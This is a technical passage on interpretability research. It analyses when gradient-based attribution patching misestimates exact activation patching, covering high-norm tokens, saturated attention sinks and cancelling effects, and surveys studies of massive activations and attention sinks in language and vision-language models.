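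Small changes in the large coordinate cause limited error in the estimate. For example, patching (100, 1) to (110, 1) makes the estimate about 10% too large. The error depends on the relative length ‖δ‖/‖a‖, so a high norm alone does not imply a high error.

In language models, many massive activations should belong to this harmless group. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sun and colleagues, describes them as a few nearly constant coordinates in fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. If the first token is an ordinary text token ahead of the image, it can't attend to the image, so its activation is identical in both runs, and both the true effect and the estimate are exactly zero. Large activations on the visual tokens are less certain to match between runs, because changing the image might move them to other positions.

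### Sinks also collect gradient

Despite the shallow slope, a high-norm token's gradient isn't always tiny, because the residual stream carries part of it back unchanged, bypassing normalization. This bypass alone doesn't make a visual token's estimate accurate, however, because the layer where a later position attends to the token normalizes its vector first. If the vector is still long at that layer, the slope is still shallow.

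The more important counterweight is attention. When a token at position s supplies its value vector to later tokens, the gradient at that value vector is

Σ over later positions t (attention from t to s × gradient of the head's output at t),

with position s itself included in the sum. A sink receives attention from many positions, so the gradients from all of them can add up there. Chen and colleagues call the result a gradient sink. They measured it just after normalization in several language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

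Dividing by a norm 20 times the usual one would leave a gradient between half and five times the ordinary size, so we can't tell from the norm alone whether a sink's gradient is small or large. These figures come from the training loss, which depends on the model's predictions at every position. A patching score usually depends on one answer, so gradient flows back from fewer positions and may be less concentrated.

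Chen and colleagues argue that models learn massive activations to damp the gradient that accumulates at sinks during training. The gradient at a sink may therefore be moderate only because the activation is so large, and a patch that removes the large activation also removes the damping.

### A sink with 99% of the attention

Softmax also has flat regions. For a single query, if a patch changes only the sink's attention logit (the score that softmax converts into a weight), the sink's weight p is an S-shaped sigmoid function of that logit, with slope p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99.

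If the patch lowers the sink's logit by 6, the sigmoid's input falls from ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595 to −1.405. The weight then falls from 0.99 to 0.197, so the true change is −0.79. The estimate multiplies the sigmoid's slope at the original weight, 0.0099, by −6 and gives −0.06, about 13 times too small.

Attention weights must sum to one, so the weight the sink loses goes to the other tokens, whose combined weight rises from 0.01 to 0.80. Sinks are commonly explained as a way for a head to do almost nothing when its output would not be useful. If so, patching the sink could switch the head on, and every other token's contribution would grow 80-fold, compared with only sevenfold under the linear estimate.

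Reversing the patch gives a much better estimate. The slope at 0.197 is 0.158, so the estimate is 0.95 for a true change of 0.79. But if the weight goes from 0.01 to 0.99, the curve is nearly flat at both ends, and the estimate is 0.09 for a true change of 0.98 whichever run is the base. Nanda considers underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because an exact patch will expose an overestimate, but nobody may ever check a token ranked near the bottom.

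The two kinds of flatness can also multiply, because the sink's logit depends on its key, which the layer computes from the normalized vector. Suppose the logit is proportional to the normalized second coordinate, and replacing (100, 1) with (1, 1) lowers the logit by 6. The gradient then multiplies the shallow slope of the normalization by the shallow slope of the softmax. The attention weight changes by −0.79, but the estimate is −0.0008, about 940 times too small. For the reverse patch, the estimate is about +48, even though an attention weight can't exceed 1.

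### Why one more term may not help

Adding ½δᵀHδ to the estimate should remove the leading error. This works well when δ is small, but δ is large in most of the toy cases above.

| Patch | True effect | Estimate | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) to (1, 1) | 0.697 | 0.0099 | 0.0197 |
| (1, 1) to (100, 1) | −0.697 | −35.0 | +831 |
| (100, 1) to (100, 3) | 0.01999 | 0.02000 | 0.01999 |
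| Sink attention, 0.99 to 0.20 | −0.79 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Sink attention, 0.20 to 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.67 |

In the second row, the correction turns a bad estimate into a far worse one with the wrong sign. In the last row, it ruins an estimate that was only 20% off.

Higher-order terms stop helping with normalization once the patch difference δ is too long. The squared length of a + tδ, as a function of a complex number t, reaches zero at a distance of ‖a‖/‖δ‖ from t = 0. The Taylor series for the normalized vector therefore converges if δ is shorter than a and, unless the two are parallel, diverges if δ is longer. From (100, 1), the patch difference of length 99 is just under the limit, and the series converges very slowly. From (1, 1), the same length is 70 times the limit.

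The same kind of overshoot occurs in real models. On a task where Pythia-410M must complete a sentence with the right name, Zhang and Wang found that a single second-order correction raised the error on the five largest effects from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. With K steps, the bound on the remainder shrinks by a factor of K².

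In the toy example, five steps still give 0.12 instead of 0.697 in one direction and +27.6 instead of −0.697 in the other. Starting from the long vector, it takes around a hundred equal steps to come within 5%, because the last steps have to be about as short as the vector that remains. Each step needs a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas the exact patch needs one forward pass. For a token whose norm changes this much, exact patching takes less compute and gives the correct value.

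### Effects that nearly cancel

A patch often raises the score along one path through the network and lowers it along another. If the true contributions are +1.00 and −0.90, the total is +0.10. If the estimate is right about the first path but overstates the second by only 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, ten times too small. If it overstates the second path by 20%, at −1.08, the estimated total is −0.08, which has the wrong sign.

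Kramár and colleagues describe this for components that affect the output both directly and through later layers. A visual token has no direct path to the answer, but it has many indirect ones through attention. For example, one head might copy the car's colour to the final position, and a later head might suppress it there.

Cancellation can also make the estimate too large. Nanda gives the example of backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. They may compensate almost completely after a full patch, so the true effect is close to zero, but the slope at the start can still be steep.

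None of this requires a high norm, a long patch difference or a saturated sink. An ordinary token can have a badly wrong estimate because its effects happen to balance. Kramár and colleagues found that the problem depends heavily on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces it. (AtP*, their modified method, deals with it by switching off layers in the backward pass one at a time, and with saturation by recomputing the softmax.)

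### Predictions for a benchmark

The toy cases show what can happen, not how often it does. A real visual token has thousands of coordinates and many heads read it, so one flat softmax may hardly matter to the score. The theory does, however, make predictions that exact patching can test:

- Tokens that are long only in the base run should have estimates that are too small, and tokens that are long only in the other run should have estimates that are too large. Among tokens with effects well above the noise, the ratio of estimate to true effect should rise roughly in proportion to ‖a + δ‖/‖a‖. Swapping the runs should turn most of the underestimates into overestimates.
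- The relative length ‖δ‖/‖a‖ should predict the error better than the norm does. High-norm tokens that barely differ between the runs should do no worse than ordinary tokens with the same relative difference.
- Patching in a + δ/2 instead of a + δ should cut the error to about a quarter wherever the second-order term dominates. A very different ratio is a sign that the patch is too long for that term to describe it. In the two-coordinate example, the half patch cuts the error 140-fold when the base vector is long and only by about half when it is short.
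- If saturated attention is to blame, the errors should be largest where a sink's weight is close to 0 or 1 in the base run and changes a lot under the patch. Holding all attention weights at their base-run values, in both the exact patch and the gradient, should then remove most of the disagreement.
- Errors from cancellation should show little relation to the norm, and they should move to different tokens when the image pair changes. If most of the large errors look like this, setting high-norm tokens aside for exact patching will not fix the estimate.

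## Experiments on language models

Most tests comparing attribution patching with exact patching use text inputs and models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching approximates exact patching well for small components, such as the output of one attention head, but much worse for whole residual-stream vectors, which a patch on a visual token usually replaces. It is less clear how large the errors are on the most important components, and what causes them.

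### Small pieces and whole vectors

Nanda published the first comparison in 2023, testing the 12-layer model GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The score is the difference between the two names' logits.

Exact patching of residual-stream vectors shows that in the early layers only the second mention of a name matters, because every token before it is the same in both prompts. Around layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last position, and after that only the last position matters. Patching that second mention in an early layer therefore carries over the entire difference between the prompts and moves the score all the way from one answer to the other. The gradient estimate extrapolates that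 whole change from the slope at one end. One head's output usually carries only part of the difference, which may be why Nanda got better estimates for heads than for residual streams. However, he presented the work as incomplete and wanted much more data.

Zhang and Wang later measured this contrast. In GPT-2 Small, the median relative error was 5% for attention heads and 42% for the whole residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the errors were 4% and 45%. In the more recent Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 5% for heads and 46% for the output of a whole MLP layer, which is as wide as the residual stream.

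The residual-stream figures come from only 240 and 480 measurements, which is what one vector per layer on 20 prompts would give. We can't use them to determine whether the error differs between positions, let alone whether it is worse at a high-norm token.

A further test divided the residual stream into very small pieces with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of many features, most of them zero. For about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, the estimates and the exact results had a correlation above 0.999. The mean errors were also tiny, which matters because a few large effects can produce a high correlation. So the estimate can be very accurate for individual features but poor for the whole vector, as one would expect if the features interact.

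### Queries, keys and neurons that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues tested how reliably the estimate finds important components. They used four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were each neuron at each position and each head's query, key, value and output. The prompts included a pair of sentences with swapped names, a pair about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, and two unrelated passages of text. They also built a set of 120 name pairs and a set of 100 pairs that test the choice between "a" and "an". The score was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

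Attribution patching found the important components with fewer runs than any of the other methods tested for reducing the number of exact patches. These included patching random subsets of components, and patching blocks and then searching the blocks with the largest effects. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so its success doesn't depend on a carefully matched pair.

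Some important components still ranked low in the estimates. Many were queries and keys for which the patch changed the attention weights a lot, as one would expect if saturated attention were the cause. Kramár and colleagues address this by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. For a query, they combine the query from the other run with the base run's keys, compute the new attention weights, and multiply each weight's change by the gradient at that weight.

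A key needs more work because it affects every later query. Suppose a key has attention weight p for some query, and the patch changes its attention logit by Δ. The new weight is

p′ = σ(ln(p/(1 − p)) + Δ),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The weights of all other tokens change by the same factor, (1 − p′)/(1 − p). For the sink that had 99% of the attention and lost 6 from its logit, p′ is 0.197 and the factor is 80, which is the exact answer that the ordinary gradient missed. This shortcut makes the cost grow with the square of the sequence length instead of its cube, a large saving with 1,600 visual tokens. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

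The formula is not specific to text, so it should work equally well for a visual token's key. However, patching the token's whole vector also changes its keys and values in many heads, in that layer and later ones, so recomputing a single softmax would remove only part of the error.

The other class of missed components has effects that nearly cancel. AtP* handles these with a step called GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, recomputes all the estimates, and repeats this for every layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Kramár and colleagues describe this as dropout, though it goes through the layers in order and is not random.

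In the earlier example, a component has estimated effects of +1.00 and −0.99, which add up to 0.01, while the true total is 0.10. Suppose the two effects pass through different later layers of a 28-layer model. Removing one of those layers gives an absolute estimate of 0.99, and removing the other gives 1.00. Removing the component's own layer gives zero, and removing any of the other 25 layers gives 0.01. The result is 2.24/27, or about 0.083. It is close to the true value only by luck, but the component is no longer near the bottom of the list. The method requires 28 backward passes, or about half that if intermediate results are reused, and it loses the effect's sign.

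On the Barcelona pair in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop brought three badly missed neurons much closer to their true ranks. For two of them, the direct effect on the output was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect. If cancellation also caused that miss, it occurred among indirect paths, which are the only kind a visual token has.

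GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs. They recommend the full method for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Explaining one answer about one image is a single-pair case.

The direction of the patch also mattered. On the name pairs, AtP* did notably worse when clean activations were patched into the corrupted run, and the AtP* paper found no satisfactory explanation. Nanda's tests and the robot-model study by Wulff and Cangelosi both patch in that direction, so the good results for AtP* may not fully apply to them.

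### Errors on the five largest effects

Kramár and colleagues evaluated rankings and did not check how close the estimates were to the true effects. Zhang and Wang checked this in models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B. They used the name task, a set of factual prompts, and a "greater-than" task, in which the prompt describes a war that lasted from a year in the 1700s to "the year 17" and the model should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. For the factual prompts and the greater-than task, they made the corrupted prompt by replacing one early token with a random one. The score was the log-probability of the correct next token.

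The table shows the top-k error (k = 5) for attention heads, in percent. The number after each arrow is the error remaining after a five-step correction.

| Model | Names | Greater-than | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 18.1 → 3.0 | 44.1 → 23.3 | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 18.0 | 35.7 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 → 2.9 | not reported | 41.6 → 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 0.6 (one step) | 51.7 → 40.7 |
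| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 3.5 | 19.5 → 6.5 | 53.2 → 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | not reported | not reported | 60.8 → 56.9 |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model, and it shows no sign of falling in larger models. On the name task, it stays between 15% and 22% for models from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, while on factual prompts it is at least 42%. The lowest error, 7.4%, is hard to interpret because the task patches a two-digit number as a single token, but Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers.

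Gradient estimates can be close for the typical head but badly wrong for the few with the largest effects, even without high-norm visual tokens. In Pythia-410M, on 55 factual prompts, the median error over all heads was 4%, but the error on the five largest effects was 69%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two figures were 5% and 42%.

The rankings also appear to agree more closely in aggregate than on individual prompts. Zhang and Wang computed their Kendall correlations after averaging each head's scores over prompts. The highest correlation, 0.72, was for factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, but on those prompts the estimated top five heads included an average of 47% of the true top five. The figure for factual prompts in Pythia-410M was 31%. Screening by the estimated top five would therefore have missed more than half of the true top five on factual prompts. On the name task, it would have kept 78% to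 88%, depending on the model.

The GPT-2 head that ranks 7th by true effect and 27th by estimate is a duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has occurred before. Its true effect on the name task was 0.765, and its estimate was 0.174. A second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but closed less than half of the gap to the true effect. Zhang and Wang describe the head as typical of a pattern in which the gradient underestimates heads whose clean activations have a large norm, because swapping the names then produces a large patch difference. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the suspected problem with high-norm visual tokens, but it concerns the norm of a head's output, and they give no figures broken down by that norm.

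### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute the errors to the later layers of the network, mainly because a neuron's own curvature is a poor predictor of the final score's curvature. When they tried to correct the estimates using only the neuron's own curvature, the error rose above 750%.

The conclusion holds for attention heads because the patched activation is the head's output, which has already passed through the softmax, so any curvature must come from later steps. It also holds for visual tokens, because a residual-stream vector has no nonlinearity of its own. The later steps include the normalization at the start of the next layer, so the conclusion is compatible with the argument that normalization causes bad estimates for high-norm tokens.

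Kramár and colleagues found that gradient estimates for neurons were more accurate at the output than at the input. Let z be a neuron's input, f its nonlinear function and h = f(z) its output. Replacing z with its value from the other run has exactly the same effect as replacing h, but the estimates differ because the gradient at z also has to approximate f. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% at the input and 6% at the output, so most of the error at the input came from f. Kramár and colleagues chose to patch neuron outputs for this reason.

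The two results are easier to reconcile once the curvature at z is written out:

d²M/dz² = M′(h) f″(z) + M″(h) f′(z)².

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by the slope of the later network, and the second is the later network's curvature. Zhang and Wang compare the left-hand side with f″(z) alone, leaving out M′(h). Since M′(h) varies from neuron to neuron, a low correlation is unsurprising even if the first term dominates. The warning against judging an estimate from the patched component alone still holds.

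### Integrated gradients and second-order steps

All the corrections being compared use more information about the path between the two activations. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points along the path, so it approaches the true effect as the number of points grows. The other two apply a second-order correction, one in a single step and the other in several steps.

A single second-order step works when the patch moves the activation a short distance. On the name task, it reduced the error from 15% to 6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 20% to 8% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M it overshot, as in the earlier toy cases, and the error rose to 47%. The same correction can help at one distance and overshoot at another if the score levels off. For example, suppose the score is 1 − e^(−x) and the patch starts at x = 0. At x = 1, the true effect is 0.63, and the second-order estimate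 of 0.5 is closer than the linear estimate of 1. At x = 3, the true effect is 0.95, the linear estimate is 3 and the second-order estimate is −1.5. Covering the same distance in five second-order steps gives 0.88.

Kendall correlation barely reflected the damage in Pythia-410M. It rose from 0.350 to 0.352, while a measure of how well the method ordered the top five heads fell from 1.00 to 0.70.

With equal compute, the second-order method with five steps and integrated gradients with ten points were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method did better on the other two. But neither method removes all of the error, and the remaining error is hard to explain by curvature. On the name task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17% with ten points and 18% with 35. If the second-order method's error were a constant plus a term inversely proportional to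 the square of the number of steps, the constant estimated from its results for one and five steps would also be about 17%. On factual prompts, the two methods' errors were within one percentage point of each other in each of three models, but they were still between 32% and 64%.

Averaging the gradient over enough points on the path should converge to the true effect. When two different methods seem to converge to a different value, the most likely cause is a mismatch between what the exact patch changed and what the gradient followed. Rounding is less likely, since it should distort small effects most, and the median head in Pythia-410M had an error of only 1% after one second-order step. The published results don't establish the cause. Until someone explains the gap, the 42% to 69% on factual prompts is poor evidence for how much error the linear approximation itself causes. The name task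 is better evidence, because the correction removed about four fifths of the error in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama.

Compute is a more basic obstacle for visual tokens. Following each component's path separately takes several forward and backward passes per component. With ten points per head, the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B required 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 days on one GPU per task. Ten points for each of the 44,800 residual-stream vectors in the 1,120-pixel example would take 448,000 forward and backward passes, while exact activation patching would take only 44,800 forward passes.

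Zhang and Wang avoid this cost by computing the second-order correction for all components at once. On Pythia-410M that took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. They multiply H by the patch differences of all components together and read off each component's share. For component i, this gives

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ over other components j (δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ).

Only the first term applies to patching component i alone. The sum describes how i interacts with components that the exact patch leaves unchanged. If the score is a₁a₂ and the patch changes both coordinates from 0 to 1, replacing a₁ alone has no effect, but the joint calculation assigns it a correction of 0.5. With 1,600 visual tokens that all change between two images, each correction would include interactions with 1,599 others in the same layer. Calculating the first term alone requires a separate calculation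 for every token, which takes more compute than exact patching.

The paper also compares these corrections with AtP*, but the comparison is only weak evidence about AtP* itself. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version because no official code was available. They describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original procedure works layer by layer. They also applied their version to head outputs, while the original softmax correction is for queries and keys. Their version reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and a single second-order step reduced it to 1.0%.

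The choice of measure could reverse a result. GIM, which changes how gradients flow backwards through the softmax, lowered the median error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. But on the five largest effects, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. Changing the softmax gradient can evidently improve estimates for typical components while worsening them for important ones, so a correction aimed at attention sinks would need to be tested on the sinks specifically.

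### GPT-2 without layer normalization

Baroni and colleagues tested the role of normalization by removing it from four GPT-2 models. As they fine-tuned each model, they replaced its normalization layers one at a time with layers that divide by a constant instead of each vector's standard deviation. GPT-2 Small needed 300 training steps, and its loss on a filtered text collection rose from 2.79 to 2.88. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy for just as long with normalization intact.

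Attribution patching was not significantly more accurate, although earlier work had suggested it would be. Most of the error on ordinary text tokens therefore presumably comes from attention and the MLPs.

The result is much weaker evidence about high-norm tokens, because the training also discouraged them. Large differences in vector length between positions made fine-tuning unstable, so Baroni and colleagues added a penalty at the final normalization layer that pulled the standard deviations at all positions towards a common value. They calculated that value without the first token and end-of-text tokens, because their vectors vary much more than the rest, but still applied the penalty to those tokens. The penalty fell quickly during training. The resulting model therefore lacked normalization and, at least at the end of the network, the unusually long vectors for which normalization should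 cause the most trouble. This means we can't use it to measure how much those vectors contributed to the error in the original model.

Another result from the same models shows that changes in length can matter. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect on a logit while holding the normalization's divisor fixed, much as Nanda's suggested variant of attribution patching does. For heads in the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate was off by 49% of the average direct effect, compared with 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero without normalization. Some of this error would probably cancel in a logit difference, since a change in the divisor affects both logits. Still, treating the divisor as constant is a poor approximation even for a single head.

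A geometric analysis by Kramár and colleagues supports similar caution. In a toy model that only normalizes a vector, fixing the divisor usually helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart but usually hurts when they are close together. They expected fixing the divisor to help with residual-stream patches but did not test this on a real model.

### From text positions to image positions

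The language model inside a vision-language model uses the same attention, MLPs and normalization as the models in these tests, so gradient attribution can fail in the same ways. Its error rates may differ, though, because text experiments usually change very little of the input. Swapping one name leaves all earlier positions unchanged, whereas editing an image can slightly change every visual token because the vision encoder mixes information across the whole image.

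In the closest text experiment, Zhang and Wang swapped whole entities, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, so several tokens changed at once. One second-order step reduced the mean error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. However, they again measured heads rather than the vectors at the changed positions.

The source of the replacement activation also affected the error. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for attention heads was 7% when the replacement came from a prompt that differed by one random token, 16% when it came from an unrelated prompt, and 18% when the activation was set to zero. If images behave the same way, estimates should be better for a pair that differs only in the colour of a car than for two unrelated photographs, and worse when a visual token's activation is set to zero. An agreement score from one kind of image pair would then not apply to another.

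Text experiments also tend to leave out the most familiar attention sink, the start-of-sequence token. Both prompts in each of the single prompt pairs that Kramár and colleagues used begin with this token, so its true effect and its estimated effect are both zero. Their results on saturated attention show what happens when a patch on another token draws attention towards or away from a sink, but not how well the gradient predicts the effect of replacing the sink itself. Experimenters make this replacement when they patch a visual token that is a sink in one image and an ordinary token in the other.

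## Where high-norm and sink tokens appear, and what they do

The text experiments leave out most of the tokens on which a gradient estimate seems most likely to fail. Most of what we know about these tokens comes from studies that observe or remove them in vision-language models. Researchers use "sink" loosely for high-norm patches in the vision encoder, visual tokens with massive activations in the language model, and attention sinks proper. A token can be any one of these without being the others. Models also differ a lot, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the example so far, has almost no massive visual activations or visual attention sinks.

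### Long patch vectors in the vision encoder

Darcet and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that several pretrained vision transformers give a few patches, called outliers, much longer vectors than the rest, as *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) recounts. These patches mostly lie in areas that resemble their surroundings, such as a plain background, and draw strong attention from the class token, an extra position that summarises the image. Outliers are usually defined as patches whose norm, or vector length, exceeds a fixed threshold. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies this definition to CLIP, a common encoder trained to match images with captions, and links outliers to global information about the image rather than to the content of their own patch.

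In the encoder DINOv2, *SinkPruner* (2026) found that 2.37% of patches had norms above 150, while most had norms below 100. CLIP's outliers have much smaller norms, so a threshold chosen for one encoder doesn't work for another. *SinkPruner* instead ranks the patches within each encoder. If Qwen2.5-VL's encoder had outliers at the DINOv2 rate, the 1,120-pixel image would have about 152 among its 6,400 patches. Qwen2.5-VL merges patches in groups of four, so between 38 and 152 of the 1,600 visual tokens would contain at least one outlier.

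That is only an illustration, because not all encoders have outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found a distinct high-norm group in OpenCLIP-B but almost none in DINOv2-B. Size probably matters, since high-norm patches emerged in *DINOv3* (2025) when Meta scaled the model to 7 billion parameters, but it can't be the only cause, because OpenCLIP-B is also small.

Register tokens take over the outliers' role. Using four registers in DINOv3 eliminated the high-norm patches, while adding attention biases instead left some of them. Many vision-language models use SigLIP2, whose released versions have no trained registers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found SigLIP2's outliers substantially more severe. Adding a register at inference, without further training, reduced them.

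In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons appear to drive the outliers. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) found that outliers appear on seemingly random background patches and become very similar across images in the middle layers. For patching, an outlier's position may therefore change from one image to the next while its vector stays much the same.

### Massive activations in fixed coordinates

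Inside the language model, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that certain visual tokens received a lot of attention whatever word the model was processing. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, these tokens had massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533. The start-of-sequence token has its massive activations in the same two coordinates. To detect such tokens, Kang and colleagues compute

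φ(x) = (largest |x_d| over the sink coordinates d) / rms(x)

and call a visual token a sink if φ is at least 20. For a vector with D coordinates, φ²/D is the share of its squared length that lies in that one coordinate. The threshold therefore requires a share of about 10% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, and 11% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 3,584.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this rule selects about 1% of the visual tokens. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 25 vision-language models and found that in 21 of them it selects 83% to 100%, because the sink coordinate is elevated on every visual token. The paper therefore uses an older criterion from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024). A token meets this criterion if its activation is at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens and coordinates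 in the layer.

With this criterion, ten models had massive visual activations on some of the 300 test images and fifteen had none. The results for the Qwen models show how much the two rules differ:

| Model | Visual tokens with φ ≥ 20 | Images with a massive visual activation | Largest ratio to the layer's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 0% | 171 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 0% | 237 |
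| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 52% | 5,278 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 0% | 520 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 100% | 0% | 143 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87% | 75% | 23,579 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98% | 13% | 21,292 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 47% | 22,665 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the typical visual token has an activation about 110 times the median, and no token stands out. If that activation is similar in both runs, most of it cancels out of the patch difference. An experiment on this model could therefore show good agreement between gradient and exact patching without testing a massive activation. Qwen3-VL-4B would be a harder test.

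The zero for the 7B model is based on 300 images, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 1.3%. Ngnawé and colleagues excluded tokens that already had an activation of 100 or more in a sink coordinate when they entered the language model, so the result doesn't rule out large values inherited from the vision encoder. The studies of CLIP, SigLIP2 and DINO don't settle whether such values are inherited here, because Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder.

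### Attention sinks and the direction of their keys

Ngnawé and colleagues looked for attention sinks separately, counting a visual token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the text's attention to the image in at least one deep layer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had such a token in only 1 of 797 runs, and its most attended visual token typically received 5% to 6% of that attention.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different threshold, counting a token as a sink if it lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times a uniform share of the attention. This share equals 30% for an image of 333 tokens, but only 6.25% for one of 1,600. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs used images of roughly 324 tokens. If a token kept its 5% to 6% in a much larger image, it would come close to being a sink under this threshold.

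Evidence from a related model suggests that strong sinks are rare with the Qwen2.5 language model. InternVL3-8B also uses a Qwen2.5 language model, and its sinks receive only 2% of the attention to the image. InternVL3.5-8B has the same vision encoder but a Qwen3 language model, and its sinks receive 24%. Multimodal training also matters. Three of the models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested share the Qwen3-8B language model but had massive visual activations on 13%, 62% and 100% of images.

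The choice of images may matter just as much. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found an average of 3.9 sinks per image, which received 66% of the image attention in the layer where sinks were strongest. Ngnawé and colleagues found an attention sink in only about a tenth of their runs on a model of the same size. The first study used large, detailed images, while the second used ordinary photographs at lower resolution, and the two may also have used different versions of the model. A sink rate measured on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

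Zhang, Martin and colleagues also tested which property identifies a sink. The best was the direction of its key. They subtract the average image key k̄ from the token's key k and from the key s of the main text sink, then take the cosine:

alignment = (k − k̄) · (s − k̄) / (‖k − k̄‖ ‖s − k̄‖).

A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sink higher than a randomly chosen other token. Key alignment had an AUC of at least 0.99 in all seven models with sinks. The norm of the token's vector had an average AUC of 0.80, but only 0.25 in one model, where sinks tended to have shorter vectors than other tokens.

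The direction also causes the sinks to draw attention, at least in the four edited models. Removing it from the sinks' keys cut their share of image attention to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. Eight random visual tokens given the text sink's key received 91% to 97% of image attention.

Massive activations usually produce attention sinks. Ngnawé and colleagues found an attention sink in 84% of the runs with a massive visual activation, nearly always on the same token. Most of the exceptions came from Molmo2-8B, which had massive visual activations in every run but attention sinks in only 24% to 34%. LLaVA-1.5-13B had attention sinks in 50 of 297 runs on one task but no massive visual activations by the strict criterion.

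A question placed after the image doesn't change the visual tokens' vectors, but it can change how much attention they receive. *SAGE* (2026) found that attention went to nearly the same image regions for different prompts in the early and final layers, but depended more on the question in the middle layers.

### Do encoder outliers become sinks in the language model?

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, report that most patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B leave the CLIP encoder with a norm below 60, but typically three to five per image have a norm above 100. The language model gave these outliers about seven times as much attention as the rest. Luo and colleagues treat them as separate from the sinks that arise within the language model, because their large activations were in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263 rather than 1415 and 2533, where those sinks have theirs. When they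 decoded individual visual tokens into words for 300 images of cats and 300 of people, the outliers were strongly associated with the main object, and other tokens much less so.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. With a CLIP threshold of 75, they found that the language model makes little use of the outliers. Its own sinks are different tokens, which the second layer's MLP turns towards the direction of the start-of-sequence token. When they averaged the outliers within each of 1,000 images, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images. The language model's sinks had a similarity above 0.95 even before the first layer. They therefore regard both the outliers and the sinks as placeholders with no image-specific meaning.

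The lower threshold admits tokens that Luo and colleagues would not count, which may explain part of the disagreement about attention. These sinks are also weak. Luo and colleagues found that an encoder outlier receives 1.13% of the attention on average, a language-model sink 1.27% and any other visual token 0.15%. If attention were spread evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, each would receive 0.17%, so both kinds of sink receive about seven times an even share. The sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B receive over a thousand times an even share.

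The high similarity is weaker evidence against image content than it seems. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c differ by √(2(1 − c)) times that length. At a similarity of 0.99, two outliers of norm 100 would differ by 14, about a quarter of the length of an ordinary vector of norm 60. That difference could carry information about a cat or a person. Averaging the outliers within each image also hides differences between them.

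Fan and colleagues deleted the encoder outliers from the input, and the average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8. Luo and colleagues gave the model only the outliers, and it still did well on questions about the whole image, although removing them helped on questions about local detail. These results are compatible. If other tokens also carry the global information, the outliers can be enough for an answer without being necessary for it.

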